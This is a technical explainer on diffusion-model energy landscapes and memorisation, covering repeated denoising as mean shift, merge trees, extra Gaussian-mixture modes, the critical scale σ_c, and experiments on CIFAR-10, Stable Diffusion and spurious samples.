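The energy plotted on a plane through three clean photographs is largely extrapolation, even if the network generates excellent images. Points on the plane are either nearly noise-free photographs or blends of the three. At σ = 0.5, a 3,072-dimensional training input lies about 27.7 away from its clean image, so the network has seen almost no inputs like those on the plane.

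### Density basins and response basins in language models

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which its layers update in turn. These lists are called activations. One can collect activations from one layer over a large body of text, train a diffusion model on them, and read −log p_σ as an energy, as for images. A basin is then a set of activations that all lead to the same mode when moved uphill in density.

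"Basin" can also mean the region around an activation in which the network's output stays about the same. We can find its border in a given direction by pushing the activation that way, running the remaining layers and measuring how far the push can go before the output changes. The border therefore depends on the later layers.

The borders between the model's responses can lie anywhere relative to the valleys of the density. Suppose the activation is a single number that is −1 or +1 equally often, and the later layers output "yes" above 0.6 and "no" below. At low noise, the border between the density basins is at 0, so an activation of 0.3 is in the basin of +1 but gets the same response as −1. The number of basins can also differ from the number of responses. If the later layers don't use the activation at all, there are two basins and one response. A single Gaussian bump with the threshold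 through its middle has one basin but produces two responses.

A diffusion model of activations is trained only on the activations, so it estimates how often the language model produces each one, and its denoiser can move an unusual activation toward common ones. It does not measure whether two activations in the same valley lead to the same output, or whether the language model's behaviour changes at a ridge between valleys. Testing this requires moving activations across the ridge and running the rest of the language model on them. Rescaling some coordinates before training would also move the valleys, because the noise is the same size in every coordinate, but it would not change the language model's response to a given activation.

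## Modes and attractors at a fixed noise level

You can find the valleys of a diffusion model's energy landscape without computing any energies, by repeatedly feeding the denoiser its own output at a fixed noise level σ. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) treat a diffusion model as a family of such iterations, one for each σ, and use them to measure how strongly a model has memorized a particular training image.

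### Repeated denoising climbs the density

By Tweedie's formula, one pass through the exact denoiser is a step of gradient ascent on log p_σ with step size σ². This step always lowers E_σ by at least half its squared length, whereas gradient ascent usually needs small steps to avoid jumping over the peak.

The iteration therefore never returns to a point it has left. If its fixed points are isolated, it converges to one of them from any starting point.

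The attracting fixed points are the modes of p_σ, though a perfectly flat-topped mode needs separate treatment. Near a fixed point x, each step multiplies a small displacement by the matrix C(x)/σ², where C(x) is the covariance of the clean point given x. The displacement shrinks in every direction if the clean point's standard deviation given x is less than σ in every direction. The same condition makes x a local minimum of E_σ, and therefore a mode of p_σ. For the data −1 and +1 at σ = 0.5, one step multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point at 0 by 4, and one from the mode at 0.9993 by about 0.005.

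Convergence can be much slower when the density is smooth. For Gaussian data of variance 1 at σ = 0.1, each step divides the distance to the mode by 1.01, so halving it takes about 70 steps.

### Mean shift

On a finite training set, the exact denoiser is a weighted average of the training points, and this iteration is a clustering algorithm called mean shift, which Fukunaga and Hostetler published in 1975. Mean shift centres a window on a point, moves the point to the weighted mean of the data under the window, and repeats until the point stops moving. Points that stop in the same place form a cluster. The user chooses the window's width, called the bandwidth, which determines the number of clusters. The exact denoiser uses a Gaussian window with bandwidth σ.

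Generation also uses mean shift, but with a bandwidth that shrinks during sampling. A step of the DDIM sampler from σ to a lower level σ′ moves the point a fraction 1 − σ′/σ of the way to the denoiser's output. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this step as a blend of the current point and one step of annealed mean shift, an older method that starts with a wide bandwidth and narrows it to find the highest mode.

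Repeated denoising at a fixed noise level and sampling can end at different points. For example, if the data points are −1 and +1 and both procedures start from x = 0.5 at σ = 2, repeated denoising gives 0.124, then 0.031, and converges to 0, the only mode at that noise level. The sampler lowers σ to zero and ends at +1. The endpoint of fixed-noise denoising is a mode of the blurred data, which may not resemble any data point.

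Some researchers add fresh noise before each round of denoising, which changes the iteration and its endpoints. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly noised and denoised images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. At low noise amplitudes, most runs decayed to trivial images, but a few settled into cycles, including one with periodic stripes. Iterating the exact denoiser at fixed σ could not produce such cycles.

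### Three regimes and the merge tree

At small σ, the exact denoiser has one attractor per training point. As σ rises, nearby points begin to share attractors, until a single one remains near the data mean. López Amado and colleagues illustrate this with 2D samples from a mixture of eight Gaussians, where the denoiser has one attractor per sample at small σ, eight at an intermediate σ and one at large σ.

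To show the whole sequence of merges, they run the iteration from every training point at many noise levels and record which points end at the same attractor. This gives a merge tree, with a branch for each attractor and a join where two attractors become one. For the data points −1, 0.9 and 1.1 from the earlier memory example, the branches of 0.9 and 1.1 join at σ ≈ 0.1, half the distance between them, and the branch of −1 joins them at σ ≈ 0.76.

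Their example has 141 training points in the plane, made up of three groups of three small clusters and one point that appears 15 times. As σ increases, points that appear only once lose their attractors while σ is still small. The repeated point keeps its attractor until it merges with the neighbouring clusters.

They then trained a small network on the same 141 points and iterated it in place of the exact denoiser. The network had the same number of attractors as the exact denoiser at 80% of the 90 noise levels they tested, and grouped the training points almost identically. A network can come close to the exact denoiser of its training set in two dimensions with so few points, but the experiments below show that large image models do not.

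### Three points with four modes

In one dimension, modes can only merge as the noise rises, as the word "tree" suggests, because blurring with a Gaussian never creates a mode. In higher dimensions, blurring can create modes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams conjectured in 2003 that N equal Gaussian bumps have at most N modes in any number of dimensions, but J. J. Duistermaat sent them a counterexample. *An isotropic Gaussian mixture can have more modes than components* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams, 2003) works it out in full.

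If three equally common data points lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, then by symmetry the denoiser returns the centre unchanged at every σ. A noisy observation at the centre could have come from any corner with equal probability, so the clean point has a total variance of 1, or ½ in each of two perpendicular directions. The centre is therefore a mode when σ² exceeds ½, or σ exceeds about 0.7071. The modes near the corners last until σ = 0.7391, so there are four modes between these two values of σ.

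With two data points, the variance lies in a single direction, so the centre becomes a mode at σ = 1, exactly when the outer modes reach it. In the triangle, the centre becomes a mode while the outer modes are still some distance away.

An exact example from Okahara and Kobayashi (2026), in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes*, makes this easy to check. Set σ² = 3/(8 log 2), which gives σ = 0.7355, and take the point halfway between the centre and one corner. Its squared distance is 1/4 to that corner and 7/4 to each of the other two, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. With the centre as origin, the three corners add up to zero, and the weighted average is

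(4y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/6 = (4y₁ − y₁)/6 = y₁/2

The denoiser returns the halfway point unchanged. All four modes have the same density at this σ, and the density at the saddle points between them is only 0.11% lower. The saddle points lie a quarter of the way from the centre to each corner.

| Noise level σ | Number of modes | Distance of the outer modes from the centre | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.992 | local minimum of the density |
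| 0.70 | 3 | 0.746 | local minimum of the density |
| 0.73 | 4 | 0.569 | mode |
| 0.7355 | 4 | 0.500 | mode |
| 0.75 | 1 | none left | mode |

As σ rises past 0.7391, each outer mode merges with the saddle point between it and the centre, at a distance of 0.377 from the centre, and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. At higher σ, an orbit that starts at a corner converges to the centre.

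A merge tree built from the training points would not have a separate branch for the fourth mode, at the centre. Orbits that start at the corners end at the outer modes until σ = 0.7391 and at the centre at larger σ, so the tree would show three branches joining at once.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams found that the fourth mode persists under very small changes to the positions, weights or widths but disappears under slightly larger ones. Okahara and Kobayashi proved that three equal-width Gaussians never have more than four modes in any number of dimensions, and that a fourth mode requires their centres to form an acute triangle.

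The extra mode at the centre exists over a wider range of noise levels when there are more points in more dimensions. Let D + 1 points lie at equal distances from one another in D dimensions, each at distance 1 from their centre. Their variance is divided among D directions, so the centre becomes a mode at σ = 1/√D, while the points keep their own modes up to a larger σ. For five points in four dimensions, both kinds exist from σ = 0.5 to 0.592. For 699 points in 698 dimensions, Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams' formulas give a range from 0.038 to 0.321, a factor of more than eight. In *Add Isotropic Gaussian Kernels at Own Risk*, Edelsbrunner, Fasy and Rote (2013) keep the noise fixed and enlarge the arrangement instead, and find that the range of sizes with an extra mode grows like the square root of the dimension.

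Random points in many dimensions tend to lie at similar distances from one another, so this case may resemble image data more than the triangle does. In such a landscape, a training point that loses its own valley falls into a central valley that has already existed for a long time.

Blurring can also separate points that used to share a mode. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams cite an older example of two hills of unequal height joined by a narrow ridge. Without blurring, the ridge leads all the way up from the lower hill to the higher one, so there is only one mode. Blurring flattens the thin ridge first, so the lower hill becomes a second mode. A merge tree is a useful summary of a particular data set, but no theorem guarantees that its branches only join.

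### The critical scale

The merge tree could be used to measure memorisation. An example that keeps its own attractor at high noise must either have a lot of probability under the model or lie far from the rest of the data.

López Amado and colleagues turn this into a test that does not require finding any attractors. They start the iteration at the example x and run it for K steps at a fixed σ. The model retains x at that σ if the point stays within r‖x‖ of x at every step, where r is a fraction the user chooses. The critical scale σ_c is the largest σ at which the model retains x. They find it by bisection, which assumes that an example that escapes at one noise level also escapes at every higher one. They checked this assumption on their trained models and found no violations.

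The answer depends on K and r. In the triangle with r = 0.5, an orbit from a corner ends exactly at the limit when σ = 0.7355, so σ_c is 0.7355 even though the corner's mode exists until σ = 0.7391. The limit also scales with ‖x‖, the image's distance from the point where all pixels are zero, so images with larger pixel values can move farther before reaching it.

#### Adding copies

One theorem is that σ_c can only rise as θ, the share of the data exactly at x, increases. At x, the exact denoiser averages x with the other data, so only the other data pull the point away. A larger θ reduces their share of the average but doesn't change the direction or strength of their pull, so the first step away from x is shorter at every noise level. The formal proof covers K = 1.

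Suppose an example makes up a fraction θ of the data, the rest sits at a single point at distance 1, and σ = 0.25. The first step from the example has length 0.032 if θ = 0.01 and 0.016 if θ = 0.02. If the iteration continues, it moves all the way to the neighbour when θ = 0.01, but settles 0.023 from where it started when θ = 0.02.

#### Distance against mass

Another theorem gives the critical scale for this two-point case, with mass θ at x and the rest at distance d. An approximate derivation takes one line. At x, the example's own weight is θ and the neighbour's is (1 − θ) exp(−d²/2σ²). For small θ, the example outweighs its neighbour as long as θ > exp(−d²/2σ²), which rearranges to

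σ < d/√(2 log(1/θ))

The proof uses the whole denoiser map, which is a tanh curve on the line between the two points. The curve gets steeper as the distance between the points grows relative to σ, and it shifts sideways as θ gets smaller. The lighter point keeps its attractor as long as the curve crosses the diagonal three times. López Amado and colleagues give an equation for the σ at which the lighter point loses its attractor, and solving it numerically gives the exact values here.

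| Distance d | Mass θ | Formula for σ_c | Exact σ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.849 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.659 | 0.490 |

Doubling the number of copies raises the exact σ_c by 5%, while doubling the distance doubles it. For duplication alone to double σ_c, the example's share of the data would have to rise from 1% to 49.7%. The formula overestimates σ_c by about a third at θ = 0.01 and improves slowly as θ shrinks, so it is a better guide to how σ_c changes than to its value.

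Real training examples have many neighbours at different distances. The corresponding rule is that x keeps its attractor as long as m, its number of copies, exceeds the sum of exp(−‖x − y_n‖²/2σ²) over all the other training points. López Amado and colleagues call this a heuristic, but on CIFAR-10 it predicted the exact denoiser's σ_c for the outliers described below to within 7–10%, compared with 43% for the formula with d set to the nearest-neighbour distance.

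### Experiments on CIFAR-10

#### Duplicated images

To test how copies affect a trained network, López Amado and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 64 of them repeated. Eight images appeared twice, eight appeared 8 times, and so on up to 800 times. The control was a published model of the same design trained without the added copies. The new model's loss on held-out images was 1–4.5% higher than the control's, so the two were not perfectly matched.

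Duplication produced memorisation. Of 50,000 images drawn from the new model, 16,605 were copies of a repeated training image. With K = 50 and r = 0.5, the median σ_c was 0.137 for held-out images and 0.142 for training images that appeared once. For images with at least eight copies, the medians ranged from 1.04 to 1.43. In the control model the same images had σ_c between 0.12 and 0.27, so the difference comes from the training, not the images.

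They report how well σ_c separates two groups as an AUC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 1.000 for images with eight or more copies against images that appeared once, but 0.528 for training images that appeared once against held-out images. So σ_c cannot be used to determine whether a model of this kind was trained on an ordinary image.

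Most of the rise in the median σ_c happened by the eighth copy. From 8 copies to 800, it grew only from 1.04 to 1.43, consistent with a logarithmic mass effect.

#### Outliers that sampling never produces

If distance matters more than mass, a model should be able to store an unusual image after seeing it once or twice, even though the image is too rare for the sampler ever to produce it. López Amado and colleagues tested this by adding images to a base set of 10,000 from CIFAR-10. The added images came from four increasingly unusual sources: other CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-100 classes with no CIFAR-10 counterpart, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and colourised handwritten digits (MNIST). They trained two models with different added images, so each added image was unseen by one of the models. Each added image appeared between 1 and 32 times in the training set.

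They drew 100,000 samples from each model and looked for near-copies of the added images. Independently, they flagged an image if its σ_c exceeded the 95th percentile for images from the same source that they had not added to either model, which fixes the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Source of the added images | Copies needed before sampling finds them | Copies needed before σ_c flags them | Share flagged among images never sampled |
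|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| House numbers | about 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured digits | about 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

The clearest case is the coloured digits, most of which the model had stored but never generated. An isolated image has room for its own basin, but the sampler rarely reaches it because the image has so little probability. Looking for basins can therefore find stored images that looking for copies in the output would miss, although it depends on a well-chosen r. The team's initial choice, 0.02, gave AUCs near 0.5 for everything except the digits. They replaced it with 0.2 after trying a range of settings, and the results were stable between 0.1 and 0.5.

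The trained models also followed the theory's ranking of distance and mass. A fit over all 288 added images gave these factors:

| Change | Formula | Exact denoiser | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the distance | 2 | 1.95 | 4.25 |
| Double the number of copies | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.49 |

Copies matter more in a trained network than in the exact denoiser, probably because each copy also gives the network another training step on that image. If each doubling of the number of copies multiplies σ_c by 1.49, then 32 copies, or five doublings, would raise it more than sevenfold, compared with a measured factor of 1.26 in the exact denoiser. The figure for distance is less certain because the added images covered less than one doubling of distance.

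#### Small training sets

Networks also memorise when the training set is small. López Amado and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. As the training set grew, the median σ_c of the 100 images common to all the sets fell from 4.67 to 0.056. With 2,000 training images, only 4 of 50,000 samples were copies, but σ_c still separated training images from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.897. A network can apparently keep training images as attractors even when its sampler almost never produces them.

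Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, had found signs of the same change with a noise-and-denoise test on photographs of faces. They added noise of σ = 0.1 to an image, denoised it, and then did both again. The noise moved the image by about 8.1 on average. In a network trained on 10 images, the two outputs were only about 0.3 apart, and both were close to the original. Images outside the training set gave two outputs that were close to each other but far from the original, which suggests that the network had pulled them to a training image. In a network trained on 100,000 images, the two outputs differed much more, and they found no discrete attractors.

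### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from captions, reproduces some of its training images. López Amado and colleagues started from examples that Webster identified in 2023. After removing duplicates and mismatched captions, they had 70 images that the model copies in full and 24 that it copies in part, such as a room in which only the curtain pattern changes. They used 94 other training images as controls. The iteration runs on the compressed version of each image that Stable Diffusion works with.

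A model like this has one landscape for each caption. The caption gap is log σ_c with the caption minus log σ_c with an empty caption, and it should be positive if the caption makes the image more probable. For the exact denoiser, a caption only changes the weights of the training images, so it acts much like a change in the number of copies. The team also computed a local version, which tests each location in the image separately and averages the absolute gaps.

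The experiments used the captioned model without guidance. With guidance above 1, the iteration climbs a different density, and its steps can overshoot and oscillate.

The baseline was a score from Wen and colleagues (2024), which measures how much removing the caption changes the network's noise prediction. The original version needs only the caption. López Amado and colleagues added a version that starts from a noisy copy of the image.

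| Score | Full copies against controls | Partial copies against controls | Full copies against swapped captions | Partial copies against swapped captions | Full against partial copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen baseline, caption only | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.606 | 0.184 | 0.902 |
| Wen baseline, with the image | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.887 | 0.696 | 0.868 |
| σ_c | 0.917 | 0.695 | 0.904 | 0.803 | 0.909 |
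| Caption gap | 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.820 |
| Local caption gap, absolute value | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.865 | 0.458 | 0.935 |

The baseline is simpler and at least as good at finding memorised images among ordinary ones. Only the local gap comes close to it, and σ_c alone does badly on partial copies.

The critical scale has an advantage when the captions are swapped. López Amado and colleagues shuffled the captions among the memorised images and tested how well each score separated the right pairs from the wrong ones. A score computed from the caption alone cannot separate them, since it is high for a memorised caption whatever image the caption is paired with. The caption gap can separate them because a wrong caption often makes the model retain an image less well than no caption does, which makes the gap negative. The largest improvement is on partial copies, 0.939 against 0.696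 for the better baseline. With 24 images in that group, smaller differences in the table, such as 0.935 against 0.902 in the last column, are too uncertain to rank the methods.

A negative gap can also reveal an image that the model has memorised without any caption. The team paired each fully copied image with five unrelated captions, then masked a quarter of the image and had the model fill it in with no caption. The model tended to reconstruct images with strongly negative gaps more accurately. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the model may retain the image equally well in both cases or in neither.

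The local gap can also show which part of a picture the model has copied. In the room example, the gap was large across the room and close to zero on the curtain, the part that varied between generated images. López Amado and colleagues present this as a qualitative result and have not yet measured how accurate the maps are.

### Exact and trained denoisers

The theorems apply to the exact denoiser of a training set, and trained networks differ greatly from it. López Amado and colleagues ran the same escape test on both and took the ratio of the two critical scales. The table gives the median ratio for each group of training images.

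| Training images | σ_c, exact denoiser | σ_c, trained network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIFAR-10, image appears once | 4.99 | 0.142 | 0.028 |
| Full CIFAR-10, 8 copies | 5.60 | 1.036 | 0.194 |
| Full CIFAR-10, 800 copies | 9.91 | 1.431 | 0.145 |
| Training set of 100 images | 7.84 | 4.674 | 0.598 |
| Training set of 50,000 images | 4.93 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Across 1,047 training images the ratio never exceeded 1, so the exact denoiser sets an upper limit in every case measured. But the limit changes little, while the networks' values vary by a factor of 335. According to the formula, going from 50,000 training images to 100 should raise σ_c by a factor of 1.53, but it rose by a factor of 83. In practice, σ_c depends mostly on how much of the training set the network has memorised, which the two theorems do not predict.

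Varying the number of steps K separates memorised images from the rest. An image with 800 copies had the same median σ_c at K = 50 and K = 500, as expected of a true fixed point. For held-out images and training images that appeared once, σ_c kept falling as K grew. The paper describes this fall as more than a hundredfold in the text, but as proportional to 1/K, hence tenfold, in a figure caption. Either way, such an image has no attractor of its own and sits on a slope. Repeated denoising at σ = 0.24 turned each of two typical examples into a uniform colour.

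So σ_c for an ordinary image depends mainly on how long the test ran. In the exact landscape of the training set, every image lies in its own valley up to a noise level of about 5, but most of those valleys are missing from the network's landscape.

At very low noise, even networks of the same design learn different slopes for the landscape. Pavlova and Wei trained two on separate sets of 100,000 faces and compared the directions in which they moved the same noisy images. The directions agreed well at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only 0.55. An attractor that appears only at such low noise may not appear in another training run.

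## Memorised, spurious and new samples as features of the landscape

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) describe how the landscape changes as the training set grows, from valleys at the training examples, to valleys at images that are not in the data, to a continuous low-lying surface. Pham's thesis repeats the experiments with revised settings and adds measurements of curvature.

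### Points on a circle

Let the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, and let R be a noisy point's distance from the centre. The squared distance from the noisy point to the data point at angle φ from it is R² + 1 − 2R cos φ. Averaging exp(−β · distance²) over all angles gives exp(−β(R² + 1)) · I₀(2βR). Here I₀(z) is a modified Bessel function, which is simply the average of exp(z cos φ) over the circle. The energy is −1/β times the log of this average:

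E(R) = R² + 1 − (1/β) log I₀(2βR)

Pham and colleagues use β = 1/(2σ²), so this is twice E_σ. It does not depend on the angle, so the minima form a ring.

Setting the slope to zero gives R = I₁(R/σ²)/I₀(R/σ²), where I₁ is the derivative of I₀. The ratio plays the same role as tanh in the two-point example. At low noise it is close to 1 − σ²/(2R), so the ring is at about R = 1 − σ²/2. The ring lies just inside the circle because the denoiser averages over an arc of data points, and that average falls inside the circle. For small R, the ratio is close to R/(2σ²), so a ring exists only if σ² is below ½.

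| Noise variance σ² | Radius of the ring of minima | Height of the centre above the ring in −log p_σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (single minimum) | none |
| 0.4 | 0.590 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.831 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 46.8 |

As the noise variance rises to ½, the ring shrinks smoothly to the centre and the landscape becomes a single bowl. The triangle's centre became a mode at the same noise variance, because both datasets have variance ½ in each of two perpendicular directions.

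#### Two, nine and a thousand points

Pham and colleagues then trained small networks on 2, 9 and 1,000 points at random positions on the circle, for 800,000 steps each. They computed the energies by following the deterministic sampler, and could calculate the divergence exactly because the data were two-dimensional.

With 2 training points, the energy minima were at those points. With 9, some generated samples clustered where there was no training point, and these clusters had lower energy than the training points nearby. Pham and colleagues call them spurious states, the term for stable states of a Hopfield network that match no stored pattern. With 1,000 points, the samples lay close to the circle, and the learned energy there resembled the formula. The two could differ away from the circle because the network had no training data there.

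How to read the nine-point plot depends on its noise variance, which both texts give as 0.15 but the thesis's figure caption gives as 10⁻⁵. At 0.15, even the exact energy has a single valley for two isolated points less than 0.77 apart, and nine points on the circle are 0.70 apart on average, so a valley between training points would not be surprising. At 10⁻⁵, the exact energy has a separate valley about 0.003 wide at each point, so a valley anywhere else must come from the network. The generated samples support the second reading, because the sampler ran down to 10⁻⁵ and still produced clusters away from the data.

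The thousand-point plot is weaker evidence of generalisation. At the lowest noise, the exact landscape would have up to 1,000 tiny valleys, on average 0.006 apart, and these would look like a continuous ring on a plot of the whole circle.

### Condensation

The exact denoiser is a weighted average of the training points, with weights w_n that add up to 1. The participation ratio, Σ w_n², measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 if a single point has all the weight and 1/m if m points share it equally, so its inverse is the effective number of points in the average.

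For N evenly spaced points on the circle, the effective number of points at a noisy point on the ring is about σN/√π, if neighbouring points are less than σ apart. With 1,000 points, it is about 56 at σ = 0.1 and 5.6 at σ = 0.01. Well below σ = 0.003, a single point has nearly all the weight.

In many dimensions the change is much more abrupt, and physicists call it condensation. The name comes from the random-energy model, in which each state has an independent random energy. At high temperature the Boltzmann probability is spread over a very large number of states, but below a critical temperature a few of the lowest-energy states hold most of it. In a diffusion model the states are the training points, the energy of each is half its squared distance from the noisy point, and the temperature is σ². Pham and colleagues credit this account of memorisation to Biroli and colleagues (2024) and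 Achilli and colleagues (2025).

For Gaussian data with variance 1 in d dimensions, we can estimate where condensation happens. Add noise to one training point to get x. That point is at a squared distance of about σ²d from x, so it contributes about exp(−d/2) to the sum Σ exp(−‖x − y_n‖²/2σ²). The other N − 1 points together contribute about N(2πσ²)^(d/2) p_σ(x), which for a typical x is

N · (σ²/(1 + σ²))^(d/2) · exp(−d/2)

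The two contributions are equal when

log N = (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²)

The right-hand side is the average of K(x), the information that a noisy point gives about the clean one. If the clean point is one of N equally likely examples, this information cannot exceed log N. So condensation begins when a noisy point carries enough information to single out one of the examples.

| Dimensions in which the data vary | Number of training points | Noise level σ at condensation |
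|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 50,000 | 11.9 |
| 3,072 | 1 billion | 8.6 |
| 30 | 50,000 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 0.58 |

The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, so the values for 30 dimensions are rough. Real images are far from an even Gaussian, with their variation concentrated in relatively few directions, so condensation should occur at lower noise than the first two rows suggest. Adding data hardly delays condensation in either case. Delaying it until σ = 0.1 would take about 10³⁰ examples in 30 dimensions and about 10³⁰⁷⁹ in 3,072.

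Below the condensation level, the exact score points toward a single training example, so a model that produces new images must have a score that differs from the exact one over a wide range of noise levels.

### Telling three kinds of image apart

To look for spurious states in image models, Pham and colleagues trained networks on data from four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and church photographs (LSUN-Church) reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They used 38 training sets from each collection, ranging from 2 images to the full collection. From each network they drew four times as many samples as there were training images, then found each sample's nearest neighbour among the training images and among the other samples.

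- A sample is memorised if its nearest training image is closer than a threshold.
- It is spurious if it is not memorised but another sample is closer than a second threshold.
- Otherwise it is new (Pham and colleagues call it "generalized").

Presumably, a sampler returns to the same image only if that image has its own basin. A spurious image has a basin with no training example at the bottom. For example, one network was trained on photographs of clothing that included shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, and it repeatedly produced the same shirt with one sleeve.

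Distances were plain pixel distances for the digits and clothing. For the other two collections Pham and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares images by the responses of a trained vision network. (The main text of the thesis names FID instead, but FID compares whole sets of images, not pairs.)

| Collection | Training images when copying starts to fall | Training images when the fall levels off | Full collection |
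|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,000 | 16,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |
| LSUN-Church | 2,000 | 16,000 | 126,227 |

Spurious samples appeared in between and were always a small minority. On CIFAR-10 they peaked at about 4% of samples, when the training set had 5,862 images.

That percentage depends on how many samples are drawn. At the peak, each network produced 23,448 samples. An image that the model generates once in 100,000 draws would have a twin in a set of that size only 21% of the time, and would otherwise count as new. Doubling the number of samples raises this to 37%. When Pham and colleagues doubled it, the spurious share rose from 4% to about 6%. The new category therefore includes some images that have basins but are generated too rarely to appear twice.

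The choice of thresholds also affects the results. Pham and colleagues set them by eye, from the gap between two peaks in each histogram of distances. For the church photographs, the 2025 paper reports that spurious samples peak at 1,000 training images for the smallest network and 4,000 for the largest. The thesis, which chose thresholds separately for each training-set size, reports 4,862 and 6,086. The stages occur in the same order in both, but the sizes at which they occur are uncertain.

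Spurious images also have a weaker link to the theory than the associative-memory comparison suggests. In the exact energy, a spurious minimum forms when several training points are too close together for the noise level to separate them. Image samplers stop at a noise level of about 0.01, and two different photographs are much farther apart than that, so merging in the exact landscape can't produce a spurious image such as a one-sleeved shirt. Such images show that the network has learned minima that the exact energy lacks. Pham and colleagues leave this possibility open when they say that spurious states need not be mixtures of stored patterns.

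### Basin volume

Pham and colleagues measured an image's basin by adding noise to it and running a deterministic sampler back to zero noise. The critical noise level is the largest from which the sampler still recovers the image. To find it, they tested 20 random draws of noise at each level and raised the level until fewer than 80% of the draws recovered the image. The critical noise level resembles the critical scale σ_c, except that σ_c is defined with the noise level held fixed during denoising.

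The distance r between the image and its noisiest recoverable version serves as the radius of a ball in d dimensions, whose volume is

V = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Memorised samples had the largest volumes, followed by spurious samples, and new samples had volumes near zero. The basins of memorised samples shrank as the training set grew, approaching the size of those of spurious samples.

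The ranking is what one would expect if the classification is sound, but the log-volumes exaggerate the differences. In 3,072 dimensions, a radius 10% larger multiplies the volume by about 10¹²⁷. The volumes also assume that each basin is a ball, though a basin may extend much farther in some directions than in others. Pham and colleagues took at most 512 images of each kind, starting with those closest to their nearest neighbour, so the three groups are not typical of their classes, and the memorised and spurious groups contain the clearest cases.

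### Curvature

The Hessian of the energy −log p_σ at x is (I − C(x)/σ²)/σ², where C(x) is the covariance of the clean point given x. If x is a memorised image, the clean point is nearly certain, so C(x) is close to zero and the energy curves upward by about 1/σ² in every direction. If x lies on a smooth surface of possible images, the clean point is uncertain by about σ along the surface, so the curvature in those directions is close to zero, and counting them estimates the dimension of the surface.

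Pham estimated these curvatures by perturbing each image slightly in 4d random directions, where d is the image's dimension (12,288 directions for a CIFAR-10 image). The learned scores at the perturbed points form a matrix, and its singular values measure how steeply the energy rises in different directions. For digits and church photographs, memorised samples had the fewest near-zero singular values, new samples had the most, and spurious samples were in between. The curvature around the training images also fell as the training set grew.

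The result did not hold for every dataset. On CIFAR-10 the spectra of the three kinds of image overlapped throughout the transition, so curvature could not separate them. A comparison on Stable Diffusion gave the expected order, but it used a few hand-picked images and is only an illustration.

The energy ranking is the least reliable of these measurements. Pham and colleagues found that spurious samples had lower energy than memorised or new ones in the middle of the transition. They calculated each energy by adding up the network's score at 20 points along an arc from the image to a random training image. At the lowest noise level, almost all of that arc passes through blends of the two images, where the network has had no training.

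### Why trained networks do not collapse

Part of the explanation is that larger networks can store more individual valleys. When Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with networks of 8.9, 20.1 and 35.7 million parameters, the spurious peak occurred at 2,568, 3,931 and 5,862 training images respectively.

Capacity alone does not determine whether a network memorises, because large networks also generalise if training stops early. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that a network begins to produce good new images after roughly the same number of training steps whatever the size of the training set, while copying starts after a number of steps proportional to that size. Between these times the network has learned what the images have in common but not yet the valleys of individual examples. With enough data, ordinary training ends before copying starts.

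In their dataset-size experiments, Pham and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network for 500,000 steps with up to 128 images per step. A network with 2,000 training images therefore went through each of them 32,000 times, and one with 50,000 images went through each 1,280 times. Some of the apparent effect of dataset size may be an effect of training time. They leave this question for later work.

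The network's architecture also limits what it can represent. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) attribute new images to networks that work locally and recombine patches from different training images. Pham suggests that the same mechanism produces spurious images. That would explain the one-sleeved shirt better than averaging whole pictures would.

### Basins during training

If individual valleys form late in training, measurements of the landscape might detect them before the model outputs any copies. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using small greyscale face photographs from CelebA. They measured the divergence of the score, which is minus the total curvature of −log p_σ, around training and held-out images. A strongly negative divergence means the score points inward from all sides.

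With 1,024 training images, the sequence was:

| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Loss on held-out images reaches its minimum |
| 65,000 | Score divergence separates training from held-out images |
| 90,000 | First copies appear among the samples |
| 155,000 | Copies exceed 1% of samples |

Like copying, the separation also came later for larger training sets, in proportion to their size. Basin volumes, measured with Pham and colleagues' method, grew around training images and shrank around held-out ones.

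Changing the dataset size and changing the training time thus lead to related transitions. The 25,000-step lead is less precise than it looks, because a sampler can already be producing copies, but too rarely for one to appear in a limited set of samples.

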